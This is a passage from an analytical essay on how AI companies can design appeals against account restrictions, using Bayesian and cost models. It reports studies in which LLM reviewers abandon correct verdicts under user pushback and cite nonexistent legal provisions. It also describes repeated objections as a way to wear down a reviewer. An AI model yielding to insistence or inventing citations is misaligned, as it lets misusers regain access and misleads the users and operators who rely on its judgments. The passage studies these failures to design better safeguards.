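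A justification can also be false. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which handles disputes over public contracts. One of the models' main weaknesses was citing legal provisions that were irrelevant or didn't exist. Newer models may do better, and an operator can easily use software to confirm that every rule a decision cites exists.

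### Reviewers that give in

Models can also abandon a correct decision because somebody objects to it. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which of two answers was better. The models rarely changed their verdicts when asked again. But when the researchers argued for the answer that the model had rejected, it reversed 49% of its verdicts. Claiming that outside experts disagreed with the verdict was especially effective.

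In a second test, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the model's verdict. The model changed 19% of its verdicts, but it didn't move toward the answer they argued for any more than when they neutrally asked it to reconsider. The challenges seem to have made the model's judgment less stable without steering it in a consistent direction.

Current AI models differ widely in how they respond to pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed conversations in which the model had already answered, with and without pushback from the user. On moral questions, pushback did not change Opus 5's answers. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only about 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned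 the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 13 points more often after the confident statement and 22 points more often after the mild questioning. An operator that tested its reviewer against only one kind of objection could easily choose the wrong model.

Across ten of the models, the effect of pushback was also almost 40 points larger on questions where the model was already unsure than on questions where it always gave the same answer. Models are likely to be unsure about difficult appeals too.

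Changing an answer can be the right response. When pressured on arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and usually reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones when a user asserted the opposite. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without any content led models to abandon correct answers and did not lead them to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that even a bare challenge can lead to self-correction if the model has enough room to reason before answering. Sonnet's recalculations fit the second finding.

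A reviewer that yields to insistence favors users who keep objecting, whether or not they were wrongly banned. Suppose an AI reviewer reverses 20% of rejections, right or wrong, when the user objects without adding new information. If each attempt is independent, an intruder who objects up to five times has a 67% chance of regaining access to the account (1 − 0.8⁵), while a wrongly banned user who gives up after one objection has a 20% chance.

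Allowing only one appeal, as OpenAI apparently does for some closures, would stop the intruder from wearing the reviewer down. But it would shut out the engineer if she got a letter from her employer a week later. A better rule would allow another review whenever the user submits something new, but not when they repeat an earlier appeal.

A reviewer has to distinguish appeals that offer new evidence from those that only repeat an objection. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that drops a correct answer when the user offers no new information from one that corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. Attempts to prevent the first behavior can also weaken the second. An operator therefore needs to test both, for example with one appeal that only repeats "this is a mistake" and another that includes a document proving it.

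The format of the appeal may matter too. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user made it in a follow-up message than when they saw it side by side with the original answer. Casual objections also swayed the models more than formal critiques did, even when the objections included little or no justification. The study used multiple-choice questions, but its results suggest that, as a precaution, the operator can give a fresh model the decision, the record and the user's written case together, instead of letting the user argue with the model that made the decision.

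### How people experience an appeal

An appeal form may do little to make a decision feel fair. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020), a large online experiment compared several ways of appealing against social media moderation with having no appeal. None of the designs made people feel more in control or see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy.

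The appeals that participants wrote help explain why. They disputed the decision, but many also objected to the purpose of the moderation, the use of automation or the inconsistency of the system. A reviewer who can only restore or remove one post cannot resolve those complaints. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) later based design recommendations on users' proposals. It opens with the example of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended while it had a policy requiring "real names." In a case like that, the rule may need correcting as well as the decision.

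The 2020 result seems to conflict with Tyler's finding that people accept unfavorable decisions more readily when they have had their say, but filling in a form isn't the same as getting a hearing. In a 2022 study of review processes for algorithmic decisions, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues found that people preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a prompt answer, and that they considered human review with participation the fairest option.

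People's preference for a human reviewer is a reason to offer one, but it isn't evidence that the human will be more accurate. A friendly reviewer who reads the classifier's verdict first could satisfy users while leaving most mistakes uncorrected.

### Building a better review

For the engineer's appeal, the operator could first show the reviewer her conversations and her explanation without the classifier's label. The reviewer would record a provisional decision or ask for missing evidence, then see the label and the reasons for it. The reviewer would still know from the appeal that the account had been restricted. The operator could weaken that clue by mixing in some accounts that had not been restricted.

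This takes longer than approving or rejecting a finished verdict, and nobody appears to have tested the full procedure on account appeals. The evidence for its parts and for other safeguards varies a lot.

| Feature | Strength of support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment before seeing the verdict | Moderate, from other tasks | Wrong suggestions misled radiologists badly, but the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment still leaned on the AI after judging alone |
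| Arguments for both outcomes | Mixed | Helped when the AI was wrong, with no overall gain in Recchia and colleagues' study |
| Enough time, and breaks | Limited | Time pressure strengthened the AI's influence on pathologists, and one ad reviewer's attention faded |
| An AI reviewer that sees both sides at once | Limited | Experiments on multiple-choice questions |
| An error count that doesn't reward finding few errors | Limited | The Veterans' Board's experience, which didn't test an alternative |
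| Power to reverse the decision | Argument, with some support | Judges at the Veterans' Board could ignore the reviewers, but the study didn't isolate this cause |
| Access to the full record, including logins and documents | Argument alone | A reviewer can't weigh evidence they never see |
| A reviewer who took no part in the first decision | Argument alone | People may defend their own earlier judgment |
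| New evidence required for another review | Argument alone | Would stop repeated objections from succeeding by chance |

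## How speed, reversibility and accuracy trade off

An operator can improve its appeals by getting more of the people it wrongly restricted to appeal, by making fewer mistakes in its reviews, or by deciding sooner. These aims compete for the same reviewers. A simple model helps to compare them, though all its numbers are made up.

### A model of 10,000 restrictions

Suppose an operator imposes 10,000 restrictions, 1,000 of them wrongful. 40% of the wrongly restricted users appeal, compared with 4% of the other 9,000. Reviewers restore access to 85% of the wrongly restricted users who appeal and to 10% of the others who appeal.

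The operator gets 760 appeals, 400 from wrongly restricted users and 360 from rightly restricted ones. Its reviewers correctly restore 340 users (85% of 400) and wrongly restore 36 (10% of 360). That leaves 660 people wrongly restricted, of whom only 60 lost an appeal and 600 never filed one.

| Change | Appeals | Rightful restorations | Wrongful restorations | Still wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
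| None | 760 | 340 | 36 | 660 |
| Reviewers wrongly reject half as many | 760 | 370 | 36 | 630 |
| Twice as many wrongly restricted users appeal | 1,160 | 680 | 36 | 320 |

Doubling the number of wrongly restricted users who appeal restores access for 340 more people, while halving the number of their appeals that reviewers mistakenly reject restores it for 30 more. Even perfect reviewers could restore access only for the 400 who appealed.

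The comparison assumes that the new appeals are as easy to judge as the old ones, which may be too optimistic. Agarwal and colleagues note that people are more likely to appeal against obvious mistakes, which auditors are also more likely to recognize. The 400 extra appellants may therefore have harder cases. But restoring only 30 of them, or 7.5%, would match the benefit of halving reviewers' mistakes.

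More appeals also mean slower decisions unless the operator hires more reviewers. If 1,160 appeals arrive each month and the staff can decide 760, the backlog reaches 2,400 after six months, which is more than three months' work. UK tribunals had a record backlog of nearly 330,000 open cases in early 2026 because new appeals had outpaced decisions, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*

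Successful appeals may take the most work to review. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) analyzed 27 appeals from an e-commerce company's records. Cases that ended in a reversal took an average of 4.9 investigative steps, and the others took 2.0. At those rates, doubling participation in the model would raise the number of appeals by 53% and the number of steps by 68%. The sample is tiny, and some reviewers may have stopped investigating once they decided to reject. Still, an operator that rewards reviewers for closing cases quickly may be encouraging them to reject appeals.

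### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Before reading an appeal, a reviewer in this model knows that one restriction in ten is wrongful. The odds that the user deserves to get access back are therefore 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the odds after the reviewer sees a piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a wrongly restricted user would supply it ÷ chance that another user would)

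Suppose 10% of restrictions are wrongful, and 60% of wrongly restricted users write that they had permission for their work, compared with 50% of rightly restricted users. Wrongly restricted users are then 1.2 times as likely to write this, so the statement raises the odds that a restriction was wrongful from 1:9 to 1.2:9, which raises the probability from 10% to only 12%.

Now suppose 60% of wrongly restricted users can supply a particular professional credential, compared with 2% of correctly restricted users. Wrongly restricted users are then 30 times as likely to be able to supply it. For a user who does, the odds of having been wrongly restricted become 30 to 9, a probability of about 77%.

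A long, detailed explanation used to be better evidence than a short one because it took effort and knowledge to write. AI has made such explanations easy to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines a similar change in job applications on Freelancer.com. It estimates that if well-written applications no longer signaled ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Reviewers who still trust a polished appeal could make the same kind of mistake.

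Reviewers can also count the same evidence twice. If a legitimate user is 30 times more likely than an impostor to have each of two independent credentials, they are 900 times more likely to have both. But a letter from an employer and a page on that employer's website may both come from one forger who set up a fake company, in which case the second item adds almost nothing.

### What proof costs

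An operator might restore access to everyone who supplies the credential and nobody else. In the model, 240 of the 400 wrongly restricted appellants have it, as do about 7 of the 360 rightly restricted ones. The rule would cut wrongful restorations from 36 to 7, keeping out 29 more misusers, but it would also cut rightful restorations from 340 to 240, keeping out 100 more honest people.

A missing credential is also weak evidence of guilt. In the model, 40% of wrongly restricted users and 98% of rightly restricted users lack it, so its absence lowers the probability of a wrongful restriction only from 10% to about 4%. The operator could instead accept the credential from users who have it and review everyone else as usual. If its reviewers were as accurate as before, they would rightly restore 376 users and wrongly restore about 42.

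Some people are more likely than others to lack proof. A self-taught security researcher may have no certificate, and a recent immigrant may have no local driver's license. For age checks, OpenAI lists residency permits and employment authorization cards among the documents its contractor commonly accepts, which should help some immigrants.

Other people have the documents but don't want to hand them over. If a quarter of the 400 honest appellants drop out for privacy reasons, the strict rule restores only 180 people. An operator may never notice, because someone who refused to send a passport looks the same in its records as someone who had no case. Checking documents also takes time, so an honest user may lose days of work even when the evidence is perfect.

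These drawbacks are a reason to ask for the narrowest proof that settles the question. For the security engineer, that is proof that her firm owns the login page.

### Do people with good cases appeal more?

In the model, wrongly restricted users are ten times as likely to appeal as correctly restricted ones, so an appeal is itself evidence of a mistake. It raises the odds of one from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%, before the reviewer reads the appeal.

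In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the economist Shavell (1995) argues that appeals can reduce errors more cheaply than making every trial more accurate. People who lose a case often know whether the court made a mistake. Letting them decide whether to appeal uses that knowledge, and the higher court has to review only some of the cases.

The theory depends on what an appeal costs the person who files it. In *Reply to a Comment* (1996), Shavell gives the condition for only the right people to appeal:

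expected gain if the decision was wrong > cost of appealing > expected gain if the decision was right

Suppose getting an account back is worth $200 to any user. A wrongly restricted user has an 85% chance of winning an appeal, so appealing is worth $170 on average. A correctly restricted user has a 10% chance, so appealing is worth $20. If an appeal takes $50 worth of time and effort, only wrongly restricted users will appeal. If it takes no time or effort, everyone will.

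Shavell's solution is to charge a fee for appeals. A refundable deposit might work better than a flat fee, because people with good cases would usually get it back. With a $100 deposit, a wrongly restricted user who appealed would lose $15 on average, while a correctly restricted user would lose $90.

Charging a fee to appeal doesn't screen out misusers if they value their accounts more than honest users do. For a fraudster who expects to make $5,000 from an account, even a 10% chance of recovering it is worth $500. A fee high enough to deter the fraudster would also deter honest users. Fees would also keep poorer users from appealing, and the DSA requires online platforms to handle internal complaints free of charge.

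Schwartz raises another objection in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995). If only people with good cases appealed, a rational judge would notice and grant every appeal. People with bad cases would then appeal too. Shavell answers that judges should consider only what happened at the trial and draw no conclusion from the appeal itself. Schwartz doubts that a rational judge would stick to this rule.

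An operator can enforce the rule more easily than a court can because it writes the reviewers' instructions and can check their work. It could use the appeal rate to plan staffing while telling reviewers not to count the act of appealing in a user's favor. Otherwise, misusers could improve their chances just by appealing.

Automation is the bigger threat to the theory. Most appeals to AI companies are already free, but writing one used to take some effort, and AI can now do most of that work. No public data show how this has changed appeals against AI restrictions, but courts and complaint bodies offer some evidence.

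*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analyzed about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterward. In a smaller sample of complaints by such plaintiffs, courts dismissed 61.1% of those that looked AI-written and 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs whose complaints looked AI-written didn't win more often. Easier drafting may have brought in weaker cases, or AI may have presented good cases badly, but the study can't separate these explanations.

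The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 54% more complaints in 2025 but opened only 19% more inquiries, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). The office attributes part of the rise to AI tools that recommended it to people seeking help. In Australia, AI-assisted claims helped raise the Fair Work Commission's workload by an estimated 70% in three years, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*.

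Automation also helps people with good cases. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* points out that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words. Some of the 600 silent users in the model might appeal if it took one minute instead of an hour.

Suppose automation raises the appeal rate to 80% in both groups. The operator now gets 8,000 appeals. Its reviewers rightly lift 680 restrictions, twice as many as before, but also wrongly lift 720. This assumes that they stay equally accurate with more than ten times the work, which is unlikely. They also can no longer treat an appeal as evidence that a restriction was wrong, because both groups are equally likely to file one.

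Shavell's argument therefore holds only in part. Wrongly restricted users still know things the operator doesn't, such as who owns a login page. But once appeals take no effort to write, the decision to appeal no longer reveals that knowledge, so the operator has to get it from the evidence users supply.

### Enough to reopen a case and enough to win it

If appeals are nearly free, an operator may not be able to review each one fully. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two standards of evidence that can help. A "triggering standard" requires enough evidence of a possible error to start a review, while an "overturn standard" requires enough to reverse the decision. They count a decision as contestable if the person gets enough information to meet the lower, triggering standard.

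The model can put numbers on both. Suppose a review costs $30, correcting a wrongful restriction is worth $200, and a wrongful restoration does $300 of harm. If p is the probability that the restriction was wrongful, a review is worthwhile when:

0.85 × $200 × p − 0.10 × $300 × (1 − p) > $30

This holds when p is above 30%. Restoring access is worthwhile when $200 × p is greater than $300 × (1 − p), that is, when p is above 60%.

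If the reviewer starts from odds of 1 to 9 that the user is legitimate, a bare statement raises the probability to 12%, which is too low either to reopen the case or to win it. The credential raises it to 77%, which is enough for both. A work email address that a legitimate user is five times as likely to have as an illegitimate one raises it to 36%, which is enough to reopen the case but not to win it. An operator that required 60% before reviewing a case would miss what a reviewer might find in the full record. Where the GDPR gives someone a right to human intervention, the operator can't refuse it on the grounds that the person's evidence is weak.

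An operator could use a quick check to decide which appeals get a full review. Shavell's *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010) gives an example in which a full court appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary screening costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The screening reveals whether the chance of success is 10% or 90%. With these numbers, a case should end if its initial chance of success is below about 23%, go through screening if it is between 23% and 69%, and go straight to a full appeal if it is higher. Screening a very strong case would waste money because the case would nearly always go on to a full appeal anyway.

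People can meet a triggering standard only if they know what to dispute. Huang and Grote describe a woman whose bank rejects her mortgage application because its records overstate her debts. The simplest remedy is for the bank to show her the records and ask whether they are correct. An AI company could likewise show a banned user the requests that led to the ban. A user whose account had been hijacked would see at once that somebody else had sent them.

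Huang and Grote also suggest letting people ask a limited number of questions about how the decision would have changed if the facts had been different, with a case worker to help them choose the questions. The limit would make it harder for attackers to find gaps in the classifier.

### Access while the review is pending

Courts face a similar problem when they decide what happens before a trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), a US appeals court considered whether a supplier had to keep a distributor whose contract it had tried to end. Judge Posner's formula multiplies the harm of each possible mistake by its probability and compares the results. Harm to third parties can count on either side.

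Applied to a restricted account, the rule is to grant interim access when:

p × h > (1 − p) × m

Suppose a wrongly restricted user who stays locked out suffers $20 of harm a day (h), and a misuser who gets back in causes $40 of harm a day (m). For the user with a credential, the probability that the restriction is wrong (p) is 77%, so the expected daily harm is $15.40 from keeping the restriction and $9.20 from lifting it, and the operator should grant access. For someone at 53%, the figures are $10.50 and $18.90, so the operator should keep the restriction.

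A longer review multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same number of days, so it raises the cost of a wrong choice without changing which side is larger. For the user with the credential, refusing access wastes about $6 a day, or $12 over two days and $86 over two weeks.

This no longer holds when irreversible harm can happen all at once. Suppose a misuser can get a working exploit within one day, causing $300 of damage and no further harm. Lifting the same user's restriction then has an expected cost of $69, however long the review takes, while keeping it costs $31 over two days and $215 over two weeks. The operator should therefore keep the restriction during a two-day review but lift it for a two-week one. Faster reviews let an operator be cautious without doing much damage to honest users.

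The risk of irreversible harm to the user can also be a reason for a faster review. If the engineer will lose a client unless she finishes by Friday, a review that ends on Thursday does her little harm, but by Monday she will have lost the client. She should mention the deadline in her appeal.

Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, argues that when a court intervenes to preserve its options, it should count only harms that its final judgment couldn't repair. In Posner's case, the distributor's losses counted mainly because the supplier was insolvent and might never pay damages. An AI company can refund a month's subscription, so the fee shouldn't weigh much in the decision. The company usually can't win back a client the user has lost, or compensate a third party harmed by someone's misuse.

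Bray also emphasizes that a court can grant an interim order for a day or a week and change it as it learns more. An operator could likewise restore access for a week under close monitoring. That would catch careless misusers, but not patient ones who behave until the week is over.

The service can also grant partial access. The table uses the same daily harms of $20 and $40, with assumed values for how much of the service's usefulness each option preserves and how much misuse it allows. The last four columns give the expected daily loss when the probability that the restriction was wrongful is 10% (no evidence), 53% (a costly appeal), 77% (a credential) or 97% (both, if they are independent evidence).

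| Access during the review | Usefulness kept | Misuse still possible | Loss at 10% | Loss at 53% | Loss at 77% | Loss at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full restoration | 100% | 100% | $36.00 | $18.90 | $9.20 | $1.20 |
| Lower tier | 80% | 30% | $11.20 | $7.80 | $5.80 | $4.20 |
| Weaker model | 50% | 10% | $4.60 | $7.20 | $8.60 | $9.80 |
| Suspension with data export | 10% | 0% | $1.80 | $9.50 | $13.80 | $17.50 |

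With these numbers, each option is best at one of the four probabilities. At 53%, either partial option is better than both full restoration and suspension. An operator that offers only full restoration and suspension would have to choose between a loss of $18.90 and one of $9.50, while a weaker model would reduce the loss to $7.20.

Partial access helps only if it removes more of the danger than of the usefulness. A lower tier that covers defensive work may achieve this for many security teams. Offering a weaker model may not achieve it if a misuser needs only modest help while an honest expert needs the best model.

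### A blocked coding request

An engineer wants a working exploit to test whether her login page is vulnerable. Her statement that she has permission is very weak evidence that she does. A letter from her employer is better, but the most useful evidence would link her to the page. The operator could send her a random code and ask her to put it on the site. An intruder who could do that would already have considerable control of the site and less need for the exploit.

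The operator can't take back an exploit once the model has written it, which argues against full interim access during a short review. But Anthropic says that people don't need its verification program to review code or patch known issues, so the blocked user may still be able to fix the flaw without proving that it can be exploited. A lower tier of access might also let her confirm the flaw while she waits.

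Her firm may not qualify for the access she wants, and waiting longer won't change that. It could hire a testing company instead. Anthropic would want that company to apply in its own name and get separate approval for client work. The target time for that approval is about a week.

### An adult in teen mode

Suppose again that 18,000 of the accounts in ChatGPT's teen mode belong to adults and 90,000 to teenagers, so the odds that a given user is an adult are 1 to 5. If an adult is 100 times as likely as a teenager to submit a government ID with a matching selfie, submitting one raises the probability that the user is an adult to about 95%. A typed statement of age can't do that, because a 15-year-old can type "I'm 30" as easily as an adult can.

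The user already has some interim access, since the account keeps working with teen limits. The daily harm is usually small and the check is quick, so making it faster would achieve little. It matters more whether adults are able and willing to prove their age. If 30% of the adults can't or won't, 5,400 of them stay in teen mode, even if the check never makes a mistake. Offering them another kind of proof would help more than a better selfie system.

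When a check wrongly verifies a minor as an adult, the mistake may last longer than expected. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age after verification, so if a teenager passes with an older sibling's ID, the system that first flagged them won't check them again. An operator could make this mistake easier to reverse by continuing to look for strong signs that a user is a minor, but adults who have already proved their age might then have to prove it again.

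### An account closed for suspected serious abuse

An operator might close an account because it suspects the user of planning violence. If a wrongful restoration would do 99 times as much harm as a wrongful closure, the operator should restore the account only when it is more than 99% sure that the closure was wrong. If the odds that the closure was wrong start at 1 to 9, the operator needs evidence almost 900 times more likely to come from an innocent user than from one planning violence, and the credential from the model is much weaker than that.

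Some appellants can offer strong evidence. Login records may show that a hijacker sent the messages, or the full conversation may make it obvious that the user was writing a crime novel. But many innocent people will have no evidence this clear. Suppose stricter reviewers restore 40% of the wrongly restricted appellants and 1% of those rightly restricted. In the model, they would rightly restore 160 people and wrongly restore about 4, while 240 innocent people would appeal and lose.

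Interim access is hard to justify here, even to a weaker model, because one answer might contribute to irreversible harm. Exporting old data is less dangerous, though the operator may have to withhold the material that led to the closure.

Although the standard for restoring such an account is high, a review should not be hard to get. An innocent user may have lost years of work and may also face a police report, so the operator should reopen the case on fairly modest evidence and have a person read the full record. It should also decide quickly, because a guilty user can't misuse the account while it is closed, and almost all the harm from delay therefore falls on innocent users.
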